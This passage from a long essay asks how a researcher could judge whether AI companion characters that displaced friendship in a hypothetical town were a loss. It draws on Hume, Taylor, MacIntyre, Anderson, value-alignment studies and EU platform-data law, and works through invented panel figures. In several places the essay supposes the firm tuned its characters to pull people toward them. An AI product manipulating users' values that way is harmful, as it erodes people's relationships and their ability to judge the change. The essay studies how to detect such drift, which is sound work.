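Outsiders then judged the Marubo. The Quint counted two mentions of pornography in the original article, including a leader's worries about what young people were watching, but hundreds of US websites ran headlines suggesting that the whole tribe was addicted to pornography. Xataka On reports that Enoque Marubo, who had brought Starlink to the villages, called the claims false and said they came from a bias that "disrespects our autonomy and identity". The community later sued the *Times*, TMZ and Yahoo for $180 million, according to ExplorersWeb's *Amazon Tribe Sues NYT Over Porn Addiction Claims*.

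404 Media's *'Remote' Amazonian Tribes Have Been Using the Internet for a Long Time* reports that the Marubo had been using the internet, and grappling with its effects, long before Starlink arrived. Even before Starlink, then, a researcher would have been wrong to recruit them as people with no exposure to the internet.

Tsainama Marubo's testimony is still useful. She thought things had got worse and wanted to keep the internet anyway. A researcher who asked only about approval would miss that combination. But she was describing her own villages. She could tell the townspeople what to look out for, such as young people losing interest in shared work, but they would have to find out for themselves whether the same thing had happened to them.

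The Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict modern technology, have much more practice at judging it. Their local congregations decide together what to allow, and can revisit the decision later. They consider how a device would affect family and church life as well as whether it is useful. For example, many congregations have kept telephones out of the house but allowed several families to share one in a shed, so that people can call the vet without calls interrupting family meals.

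The Amish example is good evidence that a community can consider how a technology might affect its values before adopting it, but much weaker evidence about what those values should be. An Amish judge might object to the characters because they draw people away from church, an objection that would mean little to a townsperson who has never been to one. The Amish also approve of the way of life that formed them. Roughly 85 per cent of their children choose to join the church as adults, about the same as the share of switchers who approved of switching, and a sceptic could attribute both figures to attachment. The Amish also don't live in isolation, since many trade with or work for people who use the latest technology.

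The researcher would therefore do better to ask the Amish about their own way of life than to ask them to judge the town's. She could ask an Amish woman how often neighbours call without warning, who sits with her when she is ill, and what she finds tiresome about neighbours who can turn up at any time. The answers would help the researcher check whether the town remembers its past as friendlier than such a life really is.

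Older people in the town could answer similar questions about the years before the characters. But they have also lived through the change, and they may blame the characters for losses that came with age, such as the deaths of friends.

A language model trained only on texts from before year 0 would at least have learned nothing from the characters. Guilbeault and colleagues describe researchers using models of this kind to forecast political arguments. But if such a model could predict what people in year 0 would have written about the characters, it would also reproduce those people's prejudices, and it would mainly reflect the people who wrote a lot. The researcher would have to test its judgement like any other judge's.

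### What a condemnation is worth

In *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, Sagar (2025) develops a deeper objection to outside judges from a dialogue by Hume. Hume's narrator says that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, although both rise in the same mountains and obey the same gravity. Similarly, peoples with opposite customs all judge by what is useful or agreeable. Sagar imagines a man from the Rhine who learns that people on the Rhone drown babies. This shared standard doesn't comfort him. He realises that he would have approved of the drownings too if he had been born there, and he wonders what authority his disapproval has. Sagar thinks neither Hume nor Smith gives a satisfactory answer.

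An outsider who condemns the town is in the same position, because after ten years there she might well agree with Ines. But if this discredits the outsider, it discredits Ines too. A judgement reached by accident can also be useful. A woman who learned to swim only because she grew up by the sea can still tell when someone is drowning. So the researcher should measure how well the outsiders distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. She can use the same kind of ratio as for approval, dividing the probability that they condemn a harmful change by the probability that they condemn a harmless one.

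The table gives invented figures for four groups of outsiders, and assumes an even chance beforehand that the change was harmful.

| Outsiders | Condemn harmful changes | Condemn harmless changes | Chance of harm if they condemn | Chance of harm if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Easygoing | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Against nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

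If the stern outsiders judged 100 harmful changes and 100 harmless ones, they would condemn 80 of the harmful changes and 60 of the harmless ones, so 57 per cent of the changes they condemned would be harmful. The discerning outsiders would condemn 80 of the harmful changes but only 20 of the harmless ones, so 80 per cent of the changes they condemned would be harmful. The groups differ only in how often they condemn harmless changes. Mistaking difference for deprivation therefore makes outsiders' condemnation weaker evidence of harm, because it leads them to condemn more harmless changes.

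The easygoing outsiders rarely object, but when they do, their objection counts as much as the discerning group's. The strength of people's disapproval does not affect the calculation. A visitor who calls the town an abomination gives the researcher no information if he would say the same of any town with electric light.

As with the 340 approvals, it matters whether the verdicts are independent. Ten independent condemnations from stern outsiders, each with a likelihood ratio of 4/3, would raise the probability of harm from 50 to about 95 per cent. But the hundreds of websites that condemned the Marubo all relied on one article, so together they provided no more evidence than a single misreading of it.

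### Running a panel

The researcher can test how well outsiders tell harmful changes from harmless ones by first asking them to judge other changes, without telling them which ones she already has a view on. She might include a sect that took its members' savings, a town that gave up smoking, and a village that switched from folk dancing to football. She should choose cases on which people with very different values agree, including the townspeople of both year 0 and year 10. Such cases are probably easier to judge than the town's, so the results may overstate how well the outsiders would judge the town's change.

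She should recruit from several places whose values differ from each other's and from the town's, and check what people there use. Nobody on the panel should have money in the firm or in a rival.

Outside judges also need knowledge of the people they judge and sympathy for them, and distance reduces both. AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* points out that an ordinary impartial bystander would be poorly placed to judge events in a foreign country. Forman-Barzilai (2010) emphasises Smith's belief that physical, emotional and cultural distance limits people's ties and obligations. The researcher could have the panel stay in the town for a fortnight and read accounts of it written by switchers and by people who still put friendship first. She should also give panel members the results of the dinner test, or they may assume that all 400 switchers could have company whenever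 they liked.

They will also need to know what the townspeople mean by "friend". Englund describes a dispute between two anthropologists about such words. Paul Bohannan thought the Tiv of Nigeria had such distinctive ideas of justice that he left some of their terms untranslated. Max Gluckman compared Barotse ideas of debt, in what is now Zambia, with Roman and early English law, and thought the comparison helped show what was specific to the Barotse. The panel could follow Gluckman and compare the town's idea of a friend with the nearest equivalents at home.

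The researcher should take each person's verdict privately before the panel discusses anything, since a single confident speaker can sway a group. Two further checks would help her to separate judgement from mere dislike of the unfamiliar:

- In Hume's dialogue, a character describes Greek and Roman customs as those of a strange country, and his friend is shocked until he learns whose they are. The researcher could describe one of the panel's own customs in the same way. If people condemn it, they may be condemning the town only because it is strange to them.
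- She could tell half the panel that a town gave up friends for characters, and the other half that a town gave up characters for friends. If 70 per cent condemn the first change and 65 per cent the second, they mostly object to change.

Suppose she recruits eight people from each of three places, and 17 of the 24 condemn the town's change. The last two columns show how often a majority from each place condemned the test cases.

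| Place | Condemn the town's change | Condemned harmful test cases | Condemned harmless test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A devout farming community | 8 of 8 | 90% | 85% |
| A fishing port without the characters | 7 of 8 | 80% | 20% |
| A city with similar characters | 2 of 8 | 30% | 25% |

The total of 17 is almost useless because the farmers condemn nearly every change and the city people condemn few, whether or not the changes are harmful. Only the people from the port are good at telling harmful changes from harmless ones. The people in each place grew up with much the same values, so the researcher could treat each place as a single judge. The three verdicts together would then raise the probability of harm from 50 to 80 per cent, as would the port's verdict alone.

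She should also ask why people disagree. If the one person from the port who didn't condemn the change thinks the switchers had been lonely before, she can check the year-0 records and tell the panel what she finds. He might instead accept all the facts and say that people make too much of being needed. More facts about the town wouldn't settle that disagreement, so she should report his reason alongside those of the other seven.

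## Telling moral progress from loss when both approve of themselves

The people from the fishing port judged the town by the values they grew up with, and the researcher will judge their verdict by hers. She is probably glad that Britain abolished slavery and that women can vote, though many people in 1750 would have condemned both. If the 340 can't use their own approval to show that their change was a gain, it isn't obvious how she can use hers to show that these changes were.

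John Newton, a deeply religious man, captained slave ships in the mid-eighteenth century and had no scruples about the trade. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. By then he was judging his old life by his new values, as Ines does.

### The parity objection

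The objection to distrusting a changed population goes like this:

1. If people would approve of a change whether or not it was good, their approval is not evidence that it was good.
2. We would approve of the abolition of slavery whether or not it was good, because we grew up with the values it left behind.
3. So our approval is not evidence that abolition was good.
4. The same goes for the equality of women and for most of what we call moral progress.

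Someone could use this to argue that the 340 are in no worse a position than the rest of us, or that we should be less sure of our own values. But most people are more certain that slavery was wrong than they are of any theory about approval. They will say their confidence rests on something other than approval, and they then have to say what it is and whether the switchers could claim it too.

The second step is weaker than it looks. If slavery had survived, free people might approve of it today, but the enslaved would not. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) partly credits resistance by enslaved people with reviving the British campaign that led to the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 and of slavery in 1833. Anyone who says our predecessors would have condemned abolition leaves out the enslaved, who had the most reason to welcome it. But a slaveholder would have answered that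 their opinion didn't count, so this reply relies on one of the values in dispute.

### Truths that don't depend on approval

A moral realist thinks some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call such moral facts stance-independent. If these facts exist, abolition could be a gain and the town's change a loss, even though both populations approve. The two cases would then differ in principle, but we would still need a way to recognise the moral truth, and the switchers could claim to have found it.

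Dale and Saad examine arguments that use a value's origin to undermine it. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill gave him the belief. He could still be right by luck (one species is native there), but he no longer has any reason to think so. The firm's tuning was rather like the pill, because it would have drawn people towards the characters whether or not they were better company than friends. But the same doubt applies to the people who put friendship first. Natural selection may have made humans sociable because sociable humans left more descendants, regardless of how valuable friendship is.

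Dale and Saad argue that if evolution has undermined all our values, it has also undermined our judgement that an AI system should follow the true moral theory, whatever that turns out to be. A developer therefore could not rely on that instruction to avoid the problem. They consider arguments that discredit all our values arguably the least plausible kind. A narrower argument might discredit some values and leave us enough others to correct them with.

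Realists can also look for convergence. If many societies had separately concluded that slavery was wrong, its wrongness might be the best explanation. But according to an 80,000 Hours interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, no lasting or successful moral campaign against slavery arose anywhere until the British one in the eighteenth century, which suggests that abolition was not inevitable. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. A realist can answer that people may discover a truth only once, especially when so many of them profit from denying it. Enslaved people also rebelled in many civilisations, although people can fight their own enslavement without objecting to slavery in general.

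### Better-informed versions of ourselves

Some philosophers don't appeal to independent moral truths and instead ask what people would approve of if they had full information and reasoned well. This test can distinguish two populations that both approve of themselves when the facts would change one population's mind but not the other's. A planter who approved of slavery because he thought Africans couldn't manage their own lives would fail it, and so would a switcher who wrongly believed that her friends had stopped caring about her.

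Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises the main difficulty. A fully informed adviser would have to know what many different lives are like from the inside, but her judgment of each would depend on the kind of person she already is. Suppose both versions of Ines learned everything about both ways of life. The Ines of year 0 might be appalled that a character never needs her, while the Ines of year 10 might be relieved. If they agreed, that would be strong evidence, but otherwise someone would have to choose between them.

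*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that preferences can't settle what counts as full information, so the designers of AI systems that learn from preferences have to bring in a judgement from elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI systems should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (discussed in Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*). The last condition is the most vulnerable to drift, because ten years with the characters may also have changed who the townspeople wish they were.

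### Accepting the parity

A relativist can accept the objection and say that the town's change was a gain by its year-10 values and a loss by its year-0 values, with nothing further to find out. The relativist can still oppose slavery, and the town in year 0 could still have banned the characters, because nobody has to give up their own standpoint just because others exist. But many people can't accept relativism because it doesn't allow them to say that Newton discovered something about the slave trade, only that he changed and that we happen to share the values he ended up with.

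Sharon Street's constructivism is less drastic. As Dale and Saad describe it, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual moral attitudes. People can still be mistaken, since they may not have followed the procedure properly. But on a simple version of the view, a firm that changed enough attitudes could change the moral facts, and so make its product good by getting people to value it. A constructivist who wants to avoid this has to say whose attitudes count, and at what time.

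### Keeping what is already valuable

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) offers a different way to separate the two changes. Cohen argued that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if we could replace it with something a little better. A village that pulls down its old chapel to build a finer one has lost something, even if everyone prefers the new building.

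Cohen, a socialist, did not extend his defence of existing value to injustice, which has no value to conserve. His view therefore separates the two cases, because friendship gave the town a reason to resist the change, while slavery gave nobody a comparable reason to resist abolition. But we can apply his view only if we already know which existing things are valuable, and a planter would have said that his way of life was one of them. The view also favours whatever exists at the time, so by year 10, Ines's ten years with her character may be worth conserving too.

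Cohen's view explains how a change can be both progress and a loss. When more women took paid jobs, some streets lost the neighbours who had been home all day and looked in on the elderly. Someone can regret that without wanting women to give up paid work.

### Finding a mistake in the earlier view

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that we can compare two moral views without first agreeing on an ultimate standard, by looking at the move from one to the other. The move is a gain if it clears up a confusion or contradiction, or takes account of something the earlier view had overlooked, in a way that people who held the earlier view could recognise. Taylor observed that even people who commit atrocities rarely reject the ban on murder outright. They argue for an exception, and we can then ask whether that exception is justified.

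One way to apply this is to tell the story of a change in both directions.

| | What someone might learn in making the change | What someone might learn in reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery | A planter who thought enslaved people were content finds out what they risk to escape | An opponent of slavery finds out how profitable it is, but he never denied that |
| The town | A woman who thought only people could be good company meets a character that is | A switcher who thought company was all she wanted finds that she misses being needed |

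For slavery, only the first story describes someone correcting a mistake about whether it is acceptable. Taylor's test therefore distinguishes abolition from a mere change of taste, and Newton can say what he had overlooked. For the town, both stories are plausible, and each may be true of some people. The test counts neither for nor against the 340 as a group.

A drawback is that much depends on what "could recognise" means. Many planters lived among the people they enslaved, knew that enslaved people ran away, and still approved of slavery. If we say that these planters could have recognised the mistake had they been more honest with themselves, we are again imagining better versions of people.

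### Explaining why the rival view fails

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that a tradition can run into problems it can't solve by its own standards. A rival tradition proves superior if it can solve those problems and explain why the first was bound to get stuck on them, even if the first tradition's followers never admit defeat.

Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were well looked after and content, and so had trouble explaining why so many ran away. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, proposed that a disease he called drapetomania made them run. Abolitionists had the simpler explanation that people want to be free. They could also explain why intelligent men believed in such a disease, since those men's incomes depended on slavery.

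In the town, someone who thinks friendship matters more has to explain why most of the switchers are glad they switched. She can point to the tuning, and to friends who became harder to find. Someone who prefers the characters has to explain why 60 people regret switching and why Ines tried twice to cut down and failed. He might say the 60 are nostalgic and Ines was only trying to please her friends. Unlike the doctor's disease, these are reasonable explanations that the researcher could check. Her explanation would be harder to defend if people with untuned characters were just as glad they switched, and his would be harder to defend if people who cut down for a year were glad they did.

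On MacIntyre's account, friendship could also disappear without losing the argument. A tradition needs people who can still state its problems and answers. If the 300 die and nobody replaces them, the characters' defenders will have no rival left to explain, and their victory will show only that they outlasted it. American slavery ended through a war that left many of its defenders unpersuaded, so how a view disappears is a poor guide to whether it deserved to. MacIntyre's test can therefore distinguish progress from loss even when both sides approve of themselves, but only if someone can still state the losing view when the test is applied.

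### Whether the people affected could object

Elizabeth Anderson's *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015) draws on the history of abolition to argue that power distorts moral reasoning and that philosophers' usual methods do little to correct it. White American abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, but slavery's defenders disputed how it applied. Asking them to imagine changing places with the enslaved didn't help either. Trying to make everyone's principles and judgements consistent also failed, because both sides shared authoritarian and racist premises. Anderson thinks protest and practical experience did more. In Britain, people from across social and religious divides refused to buy slave-grown sugar, according to HistPhil.

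After abolition, people had to find out what free labour meant in practice. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the labour arrangements tried in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living. Freed people fought over the terms of their work, and these fights shaped how others came to understand freedom. She concludes that people are more likely to correct a moral bias when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results.

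This breaks the parity and gives the researcher something to look for in the town. The firm designed the experiment, profited from it and judged the results by its own users' ratings. The neighbours who lost company and the 19 singers who lost their choir had no say. Anderson would expect bias in such a setting, though the firm could still have been right about the characters by luck.

Her evidence comes mainly from one institution. Protest by those affected can't always be necessary, since children and animals have gained legal protection without campaigning for it. Those affected also don't always agree. In 1889 more than a hundred prominent British women, led by the novelist Mary Ward, signed an appeal against giving women the vote in parliamentary elections. The principle that everyone affected should have a say is also a fairly modern value, so someone who rejects equality has no reason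 to accept her test.

Elizabeth Anderson's approach has a further limit in the town's case, because her work on moral inquiry is about what we owe each other (Prindle Institute, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, 2018). It can help to judge the firm's tuning and the neighbours' complaints, but it is much less help in judging whether evenings with a character make a good life for Ines. Slavery is an easier case than the town partly because it was so clearly a wrong that some people did to others.

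### Technology that changes the standard

In the town, the technology being assessed may also have changed the values people use to assess it. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek examine this problem in *Ethics from Within* (2019), starting from the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. If the technology also changes people's values, later assessors will know more about its effects but will judge them by a different standard.

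Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display, to see how people were giving privacy new meanings. They recommend this method as a modest way to anticipate moral change, since researchers can watch a change start without predicting where it will end. In the town, a researcher who read people's messages in year 2, with their permission, might have noticed some of them starting to use "friend" for anyone who listens.

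A new meaning isn't necessarily a loss. In 1890, when newspapers had begun to print photographs and gossip about private life, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy. The technology had drawn attention to something that older ideas of property and reputation left out, the sort of omission Taylor had in mind. If "friend" came to mean anyone who listens, the word would instead lose the idea that friends also need to be listened to. People might decide they don't miss that idea, but they should at least notice that it has gone.

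### Stories about becoming wiser

AI alignment researchers have begun to use Taylor's idea directly. Edelman and colleagues argue that a system that represents people only by their preferences can't distinguish the rejection of slavery from an arbitrary change of taste. They suggest recording how values relate to each other, so that one value can count as an improvement on another if it corrects an error or omission. They hope this would also help protect people from harmful drift.

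Klingefjord and colleagues asked 500 Americans to judge whether changes in values made people wiser. A chatbot built on GPT-4 first interviewed each participant about what an AI system should consider when answering a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link marking the second value as wiser in that context. The result was 85 values and 100 links. The links were largely consistent, with only one small cycle in which each value was judged wiser than the one before.

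Participants seemed happy with the result, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. They suggest using real stories from users' conversations in future, but in the town that could make the problem worse, because most of those stories would come from the 340.

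The researcher could instead keep GPT-4's stories and reverse half of them, as she did with the outside panel. If readers thought people became wiser whichever way they moved, this would mainly show that GPT-4 writes persuasive stories. If readers clearly favoured one direction, she would still need to check whether people who had never used a character agreed with people who had grown up with one.

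## Fixing baselines and criteria before the change

Most of the tests so far relied on data the researcher had kept from year 0, such as the town's answers about friendship, the number of people who could find company at short notice, or the hours people slept. If she had started in year 10, recall bias would have kept her from reliably reconstructing those answers. She would also have had to decide what counts as a loss among people whose values had already changed, and her own might have changed too. So she has to do much of the work before the characters arrive, when nobody knows which values will change.

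### Preparing in year 0

She should record a wide range of values, because she can't go back to measure one she missed. She might ask about friendship but not think to ask about patience, or whether people like being needed. Diaries and recorded conversations help, since a later researcher can search them for things nobody thought to ask about. She should also run the dinner test and store working copies of the first characters, so that newcomers can compare them with later characters.

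Next she chooses whom to follow. If one person in ten drops out each year, only 349 of 1,000 remain after ten years, so she needs money to trace those who move away or stop answering. She should also add a group of eighteen-year-olds every year, to include people who grew up with the characters.

The comparison group should consist of whole towns, because even people without a character lose company when their neighbours stay in with theirs. The researcher could pair twenty similar towns and draw lots to decide which town in each pair gets the characters first. With only one comparison town, a factory closure there could distort every result. She can't keep the product from ten towns for a decade if people there want it, but a two-year delay would give her a clean comparison for that period. After the delay, towns where few people used the characters would still be useful.

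She then writes down which findings would count as a loss. "A decline in friendship" is too vague, because people in year 10 could argue about whether it had happened. A better criterion is that the number of people who can find human company at short notice falls by at least 100 more than in a comparison town of the same size. She should also write down what would count as a gain, such as less loneliness among people who had no friends in year 0, because otherwise she could only find losses. People who put friendship first will tend to write criteria that favour it, so some of the 300 who didn't should help write them.

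Someone outside the town should keep the criteria, since the firm would profit from softening them and the town council will change along with the town. Medical researchers publicly register a trial's main outcome before it starts so that they can't later pick whichever outcome looks best. The researcher could register the criteria in the same way, with examples of what "company" includes in case the word's meaning changes.

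### What surveys and companies already record

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered more than a hundred countries, includes a question about how important friends are in people's lives. Each round samples different people, so the survey can't show which individuals changed. Its national samples, typically one or two thousand people, also include almost nobody from any one town.

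National panels such as Germany's Socio-Economic Panel and Britain's Understanding Society survey the same people every year, so they would be a good place to add questions about AI characters now. But they can't show what a character said to anyone, and their members chose for themselves how much to use AI systems.

Companies often withhold a new feature from a random group of users, called a holdout, to measure its long-term effect. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, for example, it kept about 1 per cent of users on a chronological one for years. Holdouts could provide good evidence about value change, but companies mostly use them to measure how much people use a product, and can end them at any time. People in a holdout also live among people who have the feature, so it may indirectly affect their values too.

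An outsider may not know what the comparison group saw, either. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, report that research Meta conducted with outside academics around the 2020 US election didn't disclose that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms. The undisclosed change made the platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. Platform representatives also told some of the authors that they would rather test researchers' hypotheses themselves than hand over data.

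### Article 40

In the European Union, researchers no longer depend entirely on a company's goodwill for data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. According to Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, these services have had to give eligible researchers access to publicly visible data since 2023. Since October 2025, researchers who meet further requirements have also been able to apply through national regulators for internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists what each person saw and the results of A/B tests as examples of data they could request.

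So far researchers have obtained little internal data under the law. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had still approved none, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), a summary of a conference lecture by Katrin Weller. Companies also have to publish catalogues of their internal data, but Weller described these as highly superficial. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and learned nearly four months later that it had failed five of seven conditions.

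The law's reach over AI systems is growing. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). But the new duties apply to its search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), which may leave out the long personal conversations most likely to affect how people value friendship. The town's firm would be too small for the law to cover unless it had tens of millions of users elsewhere. Researchers must also show that they are studying a systemic risk to the EU. Harm to mental wellbeing counts as one, but a change of values that leaves people content might not.

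Researchers would need their own records even if they had full access to platform data. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, points out that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. She also cites audits in which 17.7 to 23.3 per cent of posts became inaccessible within weeks, so a researcher who applies for access years later may find gaps. Researchers also have to check the data against other sources because the platforms supply it themselves, as a Commission official acknowledges in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*.

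### Measuring human influence on culture

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have over culture. They would track the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become, and changes in how culture spreads. They would also test how well AI systems can sway people's emotions, write persuasively and invent ideologies, and monitor how AI systems already in use affect people.

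In the town, such figures might have served as a warning in year 2, when characters began to fill people's evenings, but they would not have shown whether the change was bad. Human influence could decline because lonely people had found good company, or stay high while people talked each other into something worse. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many social systems lack an external reference point for how well they serve people. They leave open how to distinguish AI systems that usefully add to human abilities from those that displace human influence. Their figures would therefore be most useful as a reason to look more closely.

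### The dead and the living

The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that it lets past generations rule later ones. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that long. He didn't think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal.

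Madison replied that the living also benefit from what the dead built, and that people can consent to old laws by not objecting to them. Neither point is likely to satisfy someone who was eight in year 0 and objects to the criteria at eighteen.

But most adults in year 10 were already adults in year 0, so for them the criteria are more like a promise to themselves. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster calls this precommitment. Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. He wants to be free only while he can hear the song, and afterwards he is glad he was tied. Ines may never return to her old values, so she might resent the criteria for the rest of her life. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about applying the idea to constitutions, because the people who write them are often binding others.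 The eighteen-year-old could likewise object that other people imposed the criteria.

One reply is that a breached criterion should trigger a public review rather than a ban. The living would still decide what to do, and could dismiss the finding, but only after reading the year-0 records and hearing from the dissenting neighbours and some outsiders.

The criteria could also expire, as Jefferson wanted laws to. This would protect the eighteen-year-old, but it would work badly where values have changed most, because people who no longer care about friendship have little reason to renew a rule that protects it. The town could at least require a final measurement and review before a criterion lapsed.

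Alternatively, the town could revise a criterion whenever it had a reason that people in year 0 could have weighed. It might discover that characters help people with dementia recognise their families, which people in year 0 would have cared about. "We don't value dinners any more" would not qualify, because it only restates the change in dispute. But someone has to judge what the earlier townspeople could have weighed. The rule could also block real progress, as it would have wherever slaveholders refused to listen to the people they enslaved.

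The review is the best of these replies, because a bad criterion then leads to extra meetings rather than the loss of a way of life. The town could still use the other two, since a review does little for people stuck with criteria that no longer make sense.

### Combining the tests

A review needs a way to put the findings together. Suppose there is an even chance that the change was a loss, and two outside panels condemn it. The first panel's verdict favours loss by 4 to 1, and the second's by 4 to 3. If the panels judged independently, the researcher can multiply:

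odds of loss = 1 × 4 × 4/3 = 16/3

That gives odds of 16 to 3, or an 84 per cent chance of loss. But if the second panel repeated the first panel's verdict, it added no evidence, and the chance is no more than 80 per cent.

Before multiplying by a second ratio, she has to ask how much more likely a loss would make the second finding, given the first. She will rarely know this exactly, so a workable rule is to group the tests that would go wrong for the same reason, use one test from each group, and multiply only across groups. In year 0, she should choose the most reliable test in each group, so that she can't later pick the result she prefers.

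| Assumption that could be wrong | Tests that would mislead together |
|---|---|
| People's present values are a good guide | Approval, life satisfaction, imagined reflection on how a value arose |
| People remember accurately | Recalled values, people's own accounts of how they switched |
| Human company matters in itself | The dinner test, diaries of time with others, verdicts of outsiders who value company |
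| The comparison towns show what would have happened | Changes in sleep, company and skills |
| The firm's records are complete | Usage figures, A/B tests, the history of the tuning |

### False alarms and missed losses

How sure the town needs to be depends on what it plans to do. A false alarm could take away the only company a lonely man has. A missed loss may become harder to reverse every year, as people who remember the old life die. If F is the harm of acting when nothing was lost, and M is the harm of not acting when something was, the town should act when

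probability of loss > F ÷ (F + M)

| Possible response | Which mistake is worse | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a public review | A missed loss, by 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Switch the characters off two evenings a week | Neither | 50% |
| Withdraw the characters | A false alarm, by 9 to 1 | 90% |

People in year 0 and year 10 may well disagree about these weights. The town should set them in advance, then report whether the weights people would choose in year 10 would change the decision.

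### A verdict on the town

Suppose the number of people in the town who can find human company at short notice fell from 850 to 500, while in the comparison towns it fell by 50. The extra fall of 300 exceeds the limit of 100, so the town has to hold a review, even though 340 of the 400 switchers approve of the change.

The review's first question is whether the switchers would, on average, have had better lives if they had kept putting friends first. It starts from a 50% probability and uses these findings, with invented ratios.

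| Finding | Loss to no loss |
|---|---|
| The outside panel, led by the fishing port, condemns the change | 4 to 1 |
| In the trial of both lives, 70% of those sent back came to prefer friends, and 10% of those sent forward came to prefer characters | 3 to 1 |
| Switchers gained 36 minutes more sleep a night than people in the comparison towns | 2 to 3 |
| 340 of the 400 switchers approve | 16 to 17 |

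Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 7.5 to 1, or an 88 per cent chance of loss. That is high enough to switch the characters off two evenings a week, but not to withdraw them. Leaving out the approvals would raise the figure by less than one percentage point.

The dinner test isn't in the table because the panel had already seen its results, and the test and the panel both rely on the value of human company. If the researcher had counted it separately, at 2 to 1, the chance of loss would have appeared to be 94 per cent, and the town would have withdrawn the characters because it had counted some of the same evidence twice.

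A different trial outcome could reverse the conclusion. If only 10 per cent of those sent back had come to prefer friends, and 70 per cent of those sent forward had come to prefer characters, the ratio might have been 1 to 3. The chance of loss would then be 46 per cent, and the town should leave the characters on. A panel verdict that favoured the change by 4 to 1 would have lowered that chance further, to 32 per cent. The trial outcome and the panel verdict are the two findings to check most carefully.

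The review also has to consider the 300 people who put friendship first in both years and lost six hours of company a week. Similar people in the comparison towns lost one hour, so the characters probably caused about five hours of that loss, whatever the switchers gained. Only evidence that similar people elsewhere had lost nearly as much could overturn that finding.
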